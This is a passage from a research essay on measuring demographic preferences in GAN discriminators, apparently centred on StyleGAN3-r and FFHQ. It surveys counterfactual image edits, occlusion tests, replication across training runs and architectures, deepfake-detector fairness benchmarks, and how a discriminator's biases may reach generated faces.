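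Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, also report that FHIBE has too few people with lighter skin and too few older people, while African and Asian ancestries are overrepresented. This is roughly the opposite of FFHQ's imbalance, so the small number of white faces could limit the comparison. Self-reported ancestry also differs from perceived race, so a study of perceived race would still need outside raters.

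To protect privacy in FHIBE, Xiang and colleagues used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as license plates. A discriminator might give a lower score to a crop that contains one of these generated patches, so anyone using FHIBE to probe a discriminator should exclude such crops.

### Building a stronger labelled set

A new set could combine the Chicago database's fixed lighting and pose with FHIBE's consent procedure and detailed labels. The backgrounds should resemble those in FFHQ, with the same mix for every group. Measuring the L* and hue angle of each person's skin both with a colorimeter and in the photograph would separate skin colour from the effects of the camera. At least nine outside raters per image could then judge perceived race.

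Testing the effect of hair length needs a different design, because even under fixed lighting, long-haired and short-haired men may differ in other ways. The simplest would be to photograph long-haired people twice in the same session, once with their hair loose around the face and once with it tied back. If hair lowers the score by hiding the contour of the face, the photograph with hair tied back should score higher, for women as well as men.

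Paired photographs also require fewer people. If the two scores for each person have a correlation of 0.7, detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations takes about 19 people, compared with 63 in each of two separate groups. Testing the effect of hair in each of the six combinations of race and gender would therefore take about 114 volunteers. Comparing the size of the effect between groups would take more.

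## Changing one property of an image at a time

In a labelled set, the groups' photographs can differ in lighting, framing and much else besides the property under study. A researcher can avoid this problem by editing one property of a photograph, such as its brightness, and comparing the discriminator's scores for the original and the edited copy. Both versions show the same person in the same pose against the same background, so none of these can account for a difference in their scores.

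No published study appears to have tested a face GAN's discriminator by changing skin, hair or facial features one at a time. Grissom and colleagues did not edit any images, so their findings on luminance and hair length are correlations. The best guides are studies that tested face classifiers and face recognition software with edited faces, and a few that altered the fine detail of images before giving them to GAN discriminators.

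### The paired difference

For photograph i, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_i = s(x_i') - s(x_i)$$

where x_i is the original, x_i′ is the edited copy and s is the raw score. Suppose 100 photographs have an average difference of −0.3, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 1/√100, or 0.1, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to −0.1.

A trained discriminator is a fixed function, so a researcher can score every photograph both with and without a change. In a medical trial, researchers have to compare groups of patients because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. If the discriminator's score falls when only the brightness changes, the change in brightness caused the fall. A correlation between brightness and score across different photographs can't establish this, because dark photographs may also be blurrier or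 show different people.

Research on gender classifiers, which guess a person's gender from a photograph, shows how much changing one property at a time can matter. Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial classifiers on portraits of members of parliament and found accuracy gaps of 24 to 36 percentage points for dark-skinned women. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) reports an experiment that changed only the skin colour in such photographs, which had a minimal effect on the classification. The paper concludes that the unequal accuracy probably comes from other features that vary with skin type, and it points to hair as an important one.

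An average can also hide an effect. If darkening raises half the scores by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, the average change is zero even though every score changed. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) suggest also calculating the average absolute change, which would be 1 in this example.

The original and the edited copy should be scored in separate batches, each with the same three other images. Putting two nearly identical images in a group of four would reduce the variety that the minibatch standard deviation layer measures, which could change both scores.

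Even a clear effect doesn't show that the discriminator is at fault. For an ideal discriminator, the log-density-ratio formula gives

$$\Delta^*=\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x')}{p_{\text{data}}(x)}-\log\frac{p_g(x')}{p_g(x)}$$

Suppose the darkened version of a picture is half as common as the original among the photographs but 0.8 times as common among the generated images. The ideal score then changes by log 0.5 − log 0.8, or −0.47. The edit causes this drop, but the lower score is correct.

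### Brightness and colour

To darken a photograph without changing its hues, software should convert the stored colour values into amounts of light, multiply red, green and blue by the same number, and convert the results back. For a grey stored as 0.5, halving the light gives a stored value of 0.36. Halving the stored value instead gives 0.25, which cuts the light by about three quarters.

Brightening is less reliable than darkening, because a channel can't go above its maximum. If the red in a patch of skin reaches the limit while green and blue keep rising, the skin becomes less red. This would be a serious flaw in a test of StyleGAN3-r, whose scores seem to depend on redness.

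Darkening also reduces contrast, since multiplying every pixel by 0.5 halves the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so a lower score might be a response to fainter detail. Moving every pixel halfway towards the image's average colour can test this, because it halves the contrast without changing the average brightness. If this edit lowers the score as much as darkening does, contrast is the more likely explanation.

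Changing one colour channel also changes luminance, but rescaling all three channels can correct this. In a grey with 0.5 units of light in each channel, raising red to 0.6 increases the luminance from 0.5 to about 0.521. Multiplying all three channels by 0.959 restores the original luminance and gives roughly 0.575 for red and 0.48 for green and blue, so the grey becomes redder but no brighter. Applying this edit to many photographs would show whether redness itself raises the score. The regression in Grissom and colleagues is only suggestive evidence that it does.

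### Skin, hair and background

Editing one part of a picture requires a mask, which marks the pixels that belong to that part. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021) used a network called BiSeNet to separate the face from the rest of each image. With masks for skin, hair and background, a researcher can change each region separately.

Darkening the skin and the rest of the picture separately can test whether the discriminator responds to dark skin or only to dark pictures. Suppose skin covers 30% of a photograph. Lowering the skin's luminance by 0.2 lowers the picture's average luminance by 0.06, and so does lowering the luminance of the other 70% by about 0.086. If both edits lower the score equally, the discriminator is probably responding to overall brightness. If darkening the skin lowers the score much more, the location of the dark pixels matters.

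Uniform darkening doesn't make light skin look like naturally dark skin, which also differs in hue and in how it reflects light. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) says the 2018 gender-classification experiment used two recolouring methods, luminance mode-shift and optimal transport. Luminance mode-shift changes the skin's typical brightness. Optimal transport matches one whole distribution of colours to another with the smallest overall change, so it can take the target colours from photographs of real skin.

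Grissom and colleagues suggest that long hair lowers scores by hiding facial contours. To test this, a researcher can paste a strip of hair from the same photograph over the edge of the cheek and jaw, then make a second copy with the strip moved outwards so that it covers only background. Both copies then contain extra hair with the same colour, texture and cut edges. If the first copy scores lower, hiding the contour probably matters. Because one strip covers skin and the other covers background, the researcher should choose photographs in which the two are about equally bright.

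### The arrangement of the face

Turning a photograph upside down preserves its colours, average brightness and fine detail. If the score hardly changes, the discriminator seems to rely on colour and texture rather than the layout of a face. If the score falls sharply, the layout must matter, but the discriminator may not be recognising the face as a whole. It might only be responding to something dark where the eyes usually are.

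Inversion is also useful combined with other edits. Suppose darkening lowers the score by 0.3 for upright faces. If it also lowers the score by 0.3 for inverted faces, the penalty for darkness doesn't depend on the face being upright. If the penalty disappears, the discriminator may be responding to something more specific, such as dark skin around the eyes.

A researcher can also cut the face into square tiles and shuffle them. This keeps the colours but creates straight seams that ordinary photographs don't contain. A control version should have similar seams but keep the face recognisable, for example by shifting each tile only a few pixels. The difference between the discriminator's scores for the two versions gives a better estimate of the effect of scrambling.

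### Fine detail

Researchers often describe detail by its spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across an image. The gradual shading of a cheek has a low frequency, while individual hairs have high frequencies. The magnitude of a frequency is how strongly it is present, and high frequencies usually have low magnitudes in natural photographs.

In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021), Schwarz, Liao and Geiger tested which frequencies a discriminator can detect. They replaced the generator with ten images whose pixels could change freely, and used the discriminator's training signal to steer these images towards ten originals. Some originals were artificial patterns with equally strong low and high frequencies. The images acquired both at about the same pace, so the discriminator could detect high frequencies when they were strong. It had trouble with weak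 frequencies, whether high or low. High frequencies are weak in natural photographs, which makes a discriminator appear insensitive to fine detail in general.

They also found that shrinking the image inside the discriminator distorted the training signal. On small celebrity photographs, a network without shrinking steps guided the images closer to the originals than any of the three usual designs did. These experiments measured how well a discriminator can correct images during training, not how an edit changes a photograph's score.

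In *SSD-GAN*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) scored edited images in the closest published example for a StyleGAN model. They changed the strength of different bands of high frequencies in 1,000 real images and averaged the scores from the first StyleGAN's discriminator. The average stayed roughly the same unless they altered a wide band, which they attribute to the discriminator's downsampling steps losing fine detail. However, an average can hide changes in individual scores that cancel out. Comparing each image's score before and after the edit would have revealed any such changes.

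In *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2021) came to a different conclusion with a GAN trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs. They replaced the high-frequency detail of each real image with that of another real image or of a generated one. Both edits break the match between an image's detail and its content, but the discriminator always gave lower scores to the images with generated detail. It must therefore have picked up something in that detail.

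The two results needn't conflict, since the studies used very different networks and image sizes. StyleGAN3-r's discriminator is closer to the one that Chen and colleagues tested, so changes to a narrow band of fine detail might have little effect on its scores. The effect of blurring is harder to predict because blurring removes a wide band. In the tests by Li and colleagues, images with no high frequencies scored higher than images with high frequencies from another real photograph, so removing detail may lower scores less than replacing it with the wrong detail.

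### Dose-response curves

A series of increasingly strong edits shows how the score changes with the strength of the edit, which a single edited copy can't show. The researcher might reduce the light in each image to 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the original, score every version and plot the average change in score against the amount of darkening. Pharmacologists call this kind of plot a dose-response curve.

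A steady slope in the plot of score against brightness suggests that the discriminator responds to brightness throughout the range. If the score stays level and then drops suddenly, the strongest edits may have produced an unnatural image, or a feature such as the edge of the jaw may have become too faint to detect. It helps to plot the scores of individual photographs too, because sudden drops at different points can average out to a smooth line.

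The slope also shows how much of a correlation the edited property can explain. Suppose that scores across a collection rise by 5 points for each unit of luminance, but editing the luminance of individual photographs raises their scores by only 2 points per unit. Luminance itself then accounts for about two fifths of the trend, and the rest must come from things that vary with it, such as backgrounds or image quality. Anyone who scores the FFHQ photographs can calculate both slopes.

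### Covering one region at a time

A researcher can find out which part of a picture drives the score by covering each part in turn. *Learning Expectation of Label Distribution for Facial Age and Attractiveness Estimation* (2020) applies this method to networks that estimate a person's age and attractiveness. The test covered part of each 224-by-224-pixel image, first with a 32-by-32-pixel square in each of 49 positions, then with a horizontal stripe in each of seven. The covered area was filled with the average values of the training images. Covering the forehead, eyes, nose, mouth or chin usually worsened the predictions most.

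For StyleGAN3-r, a square of 128 by 128 pixels would have 64 non-overlapping positions. FFHQ's alignment puts the eyes and mouth in nearly the same place in every photograph, so the average change in score at each position gives a rough map of the face. A thousand photographs would require 64,000 edited copies, which is practical because scoring is fast.

The colour of the patch can affect the score. *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network* (2016) describes covering the mouth or eyes with skin colour to avoid unnatural edges. In its example, covering the mouth greatly reduced the network's happiness score, while covering the eyes sometimes increased it. If a discriminator responds to brightness, a grey patch over dark hair might raise the score just by making the picture lighter. Filling each square with its own average colour avoids this by removing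 the detail but keeping the overall colour.

Covering two regions together shows whether the discriminator treats them separately. If hiding the eyes lowers the score by 0.5, hiding the mouth lowers it by 0.4 and hiding both lowers it by 0.9, their contributions add up. If hiding both lowered it by 1.6, each region would matter more when the other is missing. This might happen if either one is enough for the discriminator to detect a face.

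### Editing with a generative model

Hair and age are difficult to change realistically by editing pixels directly. A GAN's generator can make these changes because small adjustments to its latent vector z alter the face gradually. The researcher needs to find a direction d_a in latent space along which attribute a changes and other attributes mostly stay the same. Moving from z to z + λd_a strengthens the attribute when λ is positive and weakens it when λ is negative, with a larger |λ| producing a larger change.

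Denton and colleagues used this method to test a classifier that detects smiles in celebrity photographs. They trained a GAN on the same collection, along with a second network that estimates the latent vector for a given photograph. For each attribute, they took 800 latent vectors from photographs with it and 800 from photographs without it. They then used most of these vectors to train a linear classifier, which finds a flat boundary between the two groups, and took the direction perpendicular to that boundary. Their measure of an attribute's effect is

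$$S=\mathbb{E}_z\big[f(G(z+\lambda d_a))-f(G(z))\big]$$

where f is the smile classifier's output between 0 and 1. They varied λ from −1 to 1 and found that the output changed roughly in a straight line. Edits to age, make-up and other attributes affected the classifier even when the mouth looked nearly identical. The effects were larger for faces that started with an output between 0.3 and 0.7.

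Because gender is an unstable social category, they chose not to edit it and recommend changing only observable characteristics of a face. The same caution applies to perceived race. An edit can show how a discriminator responds to darker skin, but no single edit changes everything that leads people to assign a face to a race.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, produced a larger collection with the StyleGAN2 generator trained on FFHQ. They used people's ratings of 5,000 generated faces to find latent directions for attributes such as skin colour, hair length and gender. They then generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces, each covering every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance.

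Five people rated each attribute of each image. The project needed about 520,000 ratings, which cost roughly $6,200 at 1.2 cents each. The team had 5,713 faces after removing unrealistic and ambiguous images, and 5,335 after also removing children and teenagers. They used these to test two gender classifiers. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all affected the error rate, while skin colour had a negligible effect. On photographs of members of parliament, the same classifiers had made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues think this was probably because hair length, skin colour and gender were correlated in those photographs.

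Their result agrees with the earlier recolouring experiment, but it concerns gender classifiers, and a GAN discriminator may respond differently to skin colour.

*GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and colleagues, 2025) generated faces with StyleGAN3 and edited them with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It varied pose by up to 30 degrees, lighting from four directions, and facial expression, but not skin or hair. The 10,000 images show 200 artificial people from each of five demographic groups, with ten versions of each person.

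They used these images to compare three face recognition systems, which decide whether two pictures show the same person. They report a gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of correct matches of 6.3 points for ArcFace and 2.5 points for AdaFace. The paper's group rates imply gaps of 4.4 and 1.3 points, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Reaj and colleagues attribute 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression, but give no margins of error.

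### Traces of the editor

Editing photographs with a generative model causes a particular problem when probing a discriminator, because training a discriminator lowers the scores it gives to generated images. An edited photograph's score may fall because the picture now looks generated, even if the intended change had no effect on the score.

Researchers can measure this side effect with a sham edit, which puts the photograph through the same editing process without changing the attribute under study. With a GAN, this means finding a latent vector that reproduces the photograph and generating the face from it with λ set to zero.

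Suppose a photograph scores 1.2. The sham edit scores 0.7, and a version with darker skin scores 0.4. A direct comparison with the original suggests that darker skin costs 0.8. But the editor alone costs 0.5, so darkening costs only 0.3:

$$\text{effect of darkening}=s(x_{\text{darkened}})-s(x_{\text{sham}})=0.4-0.7=-0.3$$

Every photograph needs its own sham edit, because an editor trained on few Black faces may reproduce them less accurately. If the editor itself lowers the discriminator's score by 0.8 for Black faces and 0.4 for white faces, correcting both by the overall average would make darkening seem to lower the scores of Black faces more than it does.

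The subtraction also assumes that the sham and the real edit leave equally strong traces. A large edit may leave stronger traces than a sham at zero strength, which would make the sham too weak a control. A researcher could add a second control in which the editor makes an equally large change to something that shouldn't matter, such as the pattern on a shirt. Darkening the same photographs by changing the pixel values directly would give an independent check, because it doesn't involve a generator.

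If a researcher starts from generated faces, as Denton and colleagues and Balakrishnan and colleagues did, both versions of an image contain similar traces of the generator. The effects of these traces partly cancel when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. But the result describes how the discriminator scores generated faces, and the discriminator may respond differently to photographs.

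Faces that look real to people can still contain such traces. Schwarz and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate FFHQ photographs from StyleGAN2's faces using only their frequencies, and it was right 99% of the time. After they trained StyleGAN2 further with an extra discriminator for frequencies, the classifier was still right 94% of the time. StyleGAN2's own discriminator may not respond to these traces, because if it did, it should have pushed the generator to remove them. A sham edit is therefore needed to show how much a particular editor affects a particular discriminator.

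Reaj and colleagues used a detector to filter out unconvincing images, and they cite its 98.2% accuracy at separating real from synthetic faces as evidence of realism. In a discriminator probe, accuracy that high would be a reason for concern, because whatever the detector used to tell the faces apart might also affect the discriminator's score.

### Unintended changes

Moving an image along a learned direction often changes more than the intended property. When Denton and colleagues added make-up, the hair sometimes changed too. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening men's hair often added a beard, probably because long-haired men in FFHQ tend to have beards. They suspect this is why longer hair didn't increase the error rate for men, since a beard makes a face easier to classify as male. In a discriminator probe, such unintended changes could hide a real effect of hair or create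 a false one.

Part of the remedy is to make the directions perpendicular. Let n_h be the direction for hair length and n_g the direction for gender, both with length 1. The corrected hair direction is

$$v_h=n_h-(n_h\cdot n_g)\,n_g$$

where the dot product n_h · n_g measures how far the two directions overlap. If it is 0.6, the correction subtracts 0.6 times the gender direction. Before Balakrishnan and colleagues made this correction, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. Afterwards, the unwanted change disappeared from their examples.

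The method can prevent unwanted changes only in attributes that someone has measured. Edits made with it to turn dark-skinned men into dark-skinned women tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. People should therefore compare the sham and edited versions and note every difference they see, including ones the researcher didn't expect. A regression can then adjust for the side effects that people have rated.

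Strong edits can also produce images unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with almost no light, or a face with its eyes below its mouth, is extremely rare among both FFHQ photographs and generated faces, so a large change in score may not indicate which ordinary faces the discriminator scores higher.

A sensible limit for brightness edits is the range found in FFHQ. If 98% of its photographs had a luminance between 0.15 and 0.75, for instance, a photograph at 0.45 could lose two-thirds of its luminance before leaving that range, but one at 0.2 could lose only a quarter. Hair and skin edits have no such simple scale, so raters can judge whether each image looks real, and the researcher can check whether the effect remains after removing the least convincing images.

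## Whether other discriminators show the same preferences

Grissom and colleagues sometimes write about GAN discriminators in general, but they tested one saved network from one training run. Scoring more photographs with that network would describe its preferences more precisely but wouldn't show whether another network shares them. In their conclusion, they suggest varying the model type, initial conditions and training data next, and the training loss should be varied too. No replication or extension of their study appears to have been published by October 2026, so the evidence on all four factors is indirect.

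A replication could start with the networks NVIDIA has already released, which were trained on FFHQ for StyleGAN2 and both variants of StyleGAN3 and all share one discriminator design. A researcher could score the same labelled set with each discriminator and check whether the same groups score lowest every time.

### Repeating the training run

Each training run starts from random parameters. If these alone determined whether a discriminator favoured light or dark faces, with equal chances, six runs would all favour the same side only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Agreement among six runs would therefore be good evidence that the preference doesn't depend on the random start. Six StyleGAN3-r runs at full image size would take about 1.8 years of processor time, but runs on smaller images would take much less.

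Nobody seems to have compared discriminators' demographic preferences, but a related experiment compared many independently trained StyleGAN2 models. Pathak and Dufour (2023), in *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers reveals correlated "knowledge gaps"*, trained the models on FFHQ at 256 by 256 pixels, each from a different random start. They then froze the generators and trained separate classifiers to tell the generated faces from photographs. Unlike a GAN's own discriminator, these classifiers learned from several unchanging generators at once.

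Each classifier was trained on images from 15 generators and then tested on images from other generators. Classifiers built on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, identified 99.3% of the other generators' images as fake and at least 95% of photographs not used in training as real. The generators must therefore have made many of the same mistakes, which Pathak and Dufour call "knowledge gaps". Images from a single generator were not enough to train a reliable classifier, so each generator also made some mistakes of its own.

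Next, they trained new generators to fool one of these classifiers along with their own discriminators. For one generated image, the new generator loss was

$$L_G=-\big[\log D(G(z))+\phi\,\log C(G(z))\big]$$

where C is the classifier's probability that the image is real and φ sets the classifier's influence. A φ of 0.001 was enough. The first classifiers now caught only 2.8% of the new generators' images, although the images were no worse in quality. But fresh classifiers, trained on images from some of the new generators, caught 99.6% of the images from others. The new generators had apparently exchanged one set of shared mistakes for another. Over five rounds, the share that each round's classifiers caught was 99.3%, 99.6%, 95.7%, 93.1% and 85.8%.

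This suggests that independently trained discriminators share blind spots. A small extra penalty changed the generators' mistakes without harming the images, so the original discriminators had probably penalized those mistakes very little. However, the new generators might have learned to add faint patterns that confuse a classifier instead of correcting the mistakes. Pathak and Dufour note that neural classifiers are generally vulnerable to such patterns.

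Even so, a blind spot is a property that barely affects the score, while Grissom and colleagues found properties that seem to affect it strongly. Shared blind spots make shared preferences more plausible, but Pathak and Dufour didn't compare scores by race, gender or brightness.

Their experiment also supports reading a score as a comparison with a particular generator. The second round's classifiers caught almost none of the first round's images, which the first classifiers had detected easily. They had learned the mistakes of the generators they trained against, not a general standard for real faces. A discriminator could likewise score a photograph differently if it had trained against a different generator.

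### Changing the network design

Pathak and Dufour repeated the experiment with two other classifier designs, Inception-v3 and MobileNetV2. They trained generators to fool one classifier and then tested the images on classifiers the generators hadn't trained against. The table gives the average share of generated images that these classifiers still detected.

| Classifier used for the test | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
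|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

Images that fooled one ResNet-50 classifier usually fooled the others, but ResNet-50 classifiers still caught about three quarters of the images that fooled an Inception-v3 classifier. Networks with different designs therefore learned different things from the same kind of training data. A preference in StyleGAN3-r's discriminator might not appear in a discriminator with another design, even one trained on FFHQ.

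The MobileNetV2 classifiers also differed from one another. One generator completely fooled the classifier it had trained against, yet six of the other nine detected at least 98% of its images. Pathak and Dufour suspect that MobileNetV2 is too small to learn all the mistakes, so each copy learns only some of them. MobileNetV2 has 2.3 million parameters, while the other two designs have more than 20 million each.

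If they are right, StyleGAN3-r's discriminator, which has about 29 million parameters, should vary relatively little between runs. But three designs are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of their other differences.

### Detectors of generated faces

Detectors of AI-generated faces also separate real images from fake ones, and researchers have tested many of them on labelled faces. *FYC* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 competition on the fairness of these detectors that drew 162 teams. It also cites Trinh and Liu's earlier finding that one detector flagged 14.0% of real female faces as fake, compared with 7.7% of real male faces.

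*AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024) is the largest benchmark of this kind. It combines 400,885 real faces with 1,245,660 fake ones from 37 generation methods, including GANs, diffusion models and face-swapping software. Lin and colleagues used software to estimate skin tone from the pixels and trained networks to estimate gender and age for most of the images, so these labels contain errors.

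They trained 12 detectors on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. The table covers seven of the detectors. The false-positive rate is the share of real faces that a detector calls fake. The other columns give the largest percentage-point gap between groups in either the false-positive rate or the share of fakes caught.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Gap by skin tone | Gap by gender | Gap by age | Gap by skin tone and gender combined |
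|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 13.0% | 8.8 | 4.0 | 27.9 | 10.5 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 20.1% | 8.3 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| F3Net | 14.7% | 19.9 | 4.7 | 38.8 | 21.4 |
| UnivFD | 18.6% | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| DAW-FDD | 16.7% | 14.1 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 16.6 |
| DAG-FDD | 14.8% | 6.6 | 5.9 | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| PG-FDD | 11.0% | 6.5 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 9.6 |

The detectors more often mistook real faces for fakes when the skin was lighter, the opposite of what Grissom and colleagues found. They also made this mistake more often with women than with men, and with children than with adults. Training a network to separate real faces from fakes evidently doesn't always produce a preference for light skin.

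Lin and colleagues think the skin-tone result probably arose because the three lightest of their ten shades make up only 0.97% of the dataset. The mix of real and fake images within each group may matter too. If light-skinned faces had nine fakes for every real photograph and darker-skinned faces had three, an ideal detector's raw score would, all else being equal, be lower for light-skinned faces by log 3, or about 1.1, regardless of how many images each group contained.

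A mismatch like this can last throughout a detector's training because the collection of fakes is fixed, whereas a GAN's generator would adjust. A discriminator also trains against one changing generator, while these detectors learn from many finished generators at once. A detector's false-positive rate also depends on the score threshold for classifying an image as fake, so two groups with the same average score can have different error rates if one group's scores are more spread out.

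### Changing the training data and the loss

AI-Face has roughly as many women as men, but the detectors still wrongly flagged women more often. When Lin and colleagues increased the training data from 20% to 100% of the full set, accuracy generally improved, but the gaps between groups grew at the largest size for some detectors, including F3Net. Raising the proportion of real photographs reduced the gaps for most detectors.

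Maluleke and colleagues controlled the racial mix of the training data, but they studied the faces the GANs generated, not the discriminators' scores. Repeating their design and scoring one labelled set of faces with each discriminator would test whether the mix affects the scores. If Black faces still scored low even when they made up most of the training set, their rarity in FFHQ couldn't fully explain the original result.

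The AI-Face results also suggest that the training loss might matter. DAW-FDD and DAG-FDD use the same underlying network as Xception but are trained with losses designed to make performance more equal across groups. DAG-FDD's skin-tone gap was smaller than Xception's, while DAW-FDD's was much larger. Lin and colleagues give one figure for each detector, with no range over repeated runs, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

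*Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement. Its detector, also built on Xception, is trained more evenly across groups, with a penalty for differences between the groups' error rates. The gap across combinations of skin tone and gender was 1.5 points, compared with 10.5 for ordinary Xception, and the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of real faces overall. This network can therefore be used on this data without producing a large gap.

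In a smaller experiment that used the penalty on false-positive gaps without the rest of the method, the detector called every image fake, which gave every group the same error rate. Anyone who tries to remove a discriminator's preferences should therefore check that it can still separate photographs from generated images.

The results are mixed. *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions* (2025) reports that a fairness method improved overall detection on another dataset, *FaceForensics++*, but slightly worsened a measure of unequal false-positive rates by race, from 17.49 to 18.67.

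These studies changed detector losses. Changing a GAN's loss could have different effects because it also changes the generator. Comparing GAN losses would require ranks or standardised differences between groups, because raw scores don't mean the same thing under every loss.

### Discriminators with pretrained features

StyleGAN3-r's discriminator learned only from FFHQ and its generator's images. Projected GAN, introduced in 2021, instead passes each image through a frozen network already trained on another dataset, usually ImageNet. Small discriminators then learn to separate real from generated images using that network's features. StyleGAN-XL and StyleGAN-T later used similar designs.

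Such a discriminator's preferences therefore come partly from outside the face dataset. If the frozen network distinguishes hats more finely than jawlines, hats will be easier for the discriminator to use. A researcher could measure this influence by training the same GAN with several frozen networks and comparing the discriminators' scores on one labelled set.

Features learned from ImageNet can also distort the evaluation of a GAN. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a generator could improve its Fréchet inception distance by matching ImageNet-related features without making better images. A discriminator pretrained on ImageNet can encourage the generator to match these features. Later evaluations have often used features from DINOv2, a network trained on images without class labels.

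Among the AI-Face detectors, UnivFD is the most similar to these discriminators. It uses frozen features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and trains only a final layer to tell real images from fake ones. UnivFD had the smallest skin-tone gap of all 12 detectors, which might suggest that broad pretraining reduces bias.

UnivFD did much worse on Casual Conversations v2, a separate collection of real faces whose subjects reported their own gender. It correctly classified only 68.0% of the faces, compared with 92.9% for PG-FDD. Its accuracy gap between genders was 7.6 points, up from 1.6 on AI-Face. A pretrained network can look relatively fair on one dataset and much less fair on another, so a probe should use labelled faces from several sources.

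### Discriminators in current use

Diffusion models have replaced GANs for much image generation, but discriminators are still used to make diffusion models faster. In distillation, a student model learns to produce images similar to a diffusion model's in fewer steps, sometimes only one to four. Training the student only to copy the original model tends to give blurry images, so some methods add a discriminator that rewards realistic detail.

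Stability AI introduced Adversarial Diffusion Distillation in 2023 and used it for SDXL Turbo. The method's discriminator is built on frozen DINOv2 features. Some later methods use the diffusion model's own internal features instead. It is unclear whether anyone has probed one of these discriminators with labelled faces. Developers often release the fast generator without its discriminator, which would prevent outsiders from doing so.

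Some of these discriminators receive a text prompt or a noisy version of the image, so a probe should give every face the same neutral prompt and the same set of noise levels. A prompt that mentions long hair, for example, could raise the scores of long-haired people simply because their photographs match the text.

Researchers have begun testing aesthetic and preference scorers, which rate how attractive or appealing an image is. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested the scorers' sensitivity to skin lightness on 1,470 real faces from FairFace. The remaining demographic bias was weak and varied between scorers. Simple tests with synthetic images had given the wrong direction and size for this bias, which is another reason to probe a discriminator with real photographs as well as generated ones.

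## Why generated faces can conceal the discriminator's preferences

Most people see only a GAN's generated faces, so a preference in the discriminator matters to them only if it changes those faces. Grissom and colleagues assume that it does, because the generator learns from the discriminator's score: "if the discriminator is biased, the generator will be, as well." They scored only photographs, so they didn't test this assumption.

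An output audit, which looks for bias by examining only generated images, can miss a bias that a probe of the discriminator could find. The discriminator's score influences the generator only indirectly, so a bias in the discriminator may not reach the generator. An audit can also miss a bias that does reach it.

### From the score to the generator

With the non-saturating loss, each training step moves the generator's parameters, θ, in the direction

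$$-\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\,\frac{\partial s(G(z))}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

The last factor is a slope that gives the change in a generated image's score when the generator's parameters change slightly. The factor before it is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to 1/(1 + e^s), which is about 0.73 for an image with a score of −1 and 0.27 for one with a score of +1. Low-scoring faces therefore have more influence on each training step, but the slope determines how they change. Training might sharpen a low-scoring face's hair or straighten its teeth without changing the group it belongs to.

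Suppose a discriminator scores dark-skinned faces 1 point lower on average than light-skinned ones. If the score rises steadily as skin gets lighter, the discriminator pushes every dark-skinned generated face towards lighter skin. If the score is flat at both ends of the range and jumps in the middle, it pushes only the few faces near the jump. The group averages could be identical in both cases, so we can't predict from them how the generator's output will change.

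The discriminator also keeps learning. If the generator starts to make too few dark-skinned faces, they become more common among the photographs than in the output, and training raises their scores again. A simple calculation, which doesn't come from a published study, shows where this could end. Suppose the discriminator is ideal except for a lasting penalty b on the scores of group a. The group makes up a share d_a of the photographs and g_a of the output, and the real and generated faces within each group look alike. If the generator can freely change the shares, the pressure on them stops when both groups score the same:

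$$\log\frac{d_a}{g_a}-b=\log\frac{1-d_a}{1-g_a}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{g_a}{1-g_a}=e^{-b}\,\frac{d_a}{1-d_a}$$

With a penalty of 0.5, a group that makes up 4% of the photographs would fall to about 2.5% of the output. The two groups would then have equal scores, so comparing group averages would show no difference, even though the penalty had removed more than a third of the group's faces. Conversely, a large score gap at the end of training may mean that the generator never fully responded to the penalty.

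Two other details weaken the link between the discriminator's preferences and the generated faces. The generator gets gradients only at the images it makes, while Grissom and colleagues measured preferences among photographs. A high score for photographs of pink hair has no effect on a generator that makes nothing close to pink hair. The released discriminator is also only the last version from the training run. Earlier versions guided most of the generator's training, and their preferences may have been different.

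Still, Pathak and Dufour's generators learned to fool an added classifier even though it had very little weight in their loss, so a generator can respond to a weak but steady signal. A discriminator that penalised the same property throughout training could plausibly have a similar effect.

Short-haired white men scored highest in the labelled set, but Grissom and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Salminen and colleagues in which StyleGAN's most common output was a white woman. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the claim, in which the generator mostly makes whatever the discriminator scores highest. The broader claim could still hold, because the generator could make a larger share of white men than FFHQ contains even if white women were the largest group in its output. Nobody appears to have counted short-haired white men in StyleGAN3-r's output.

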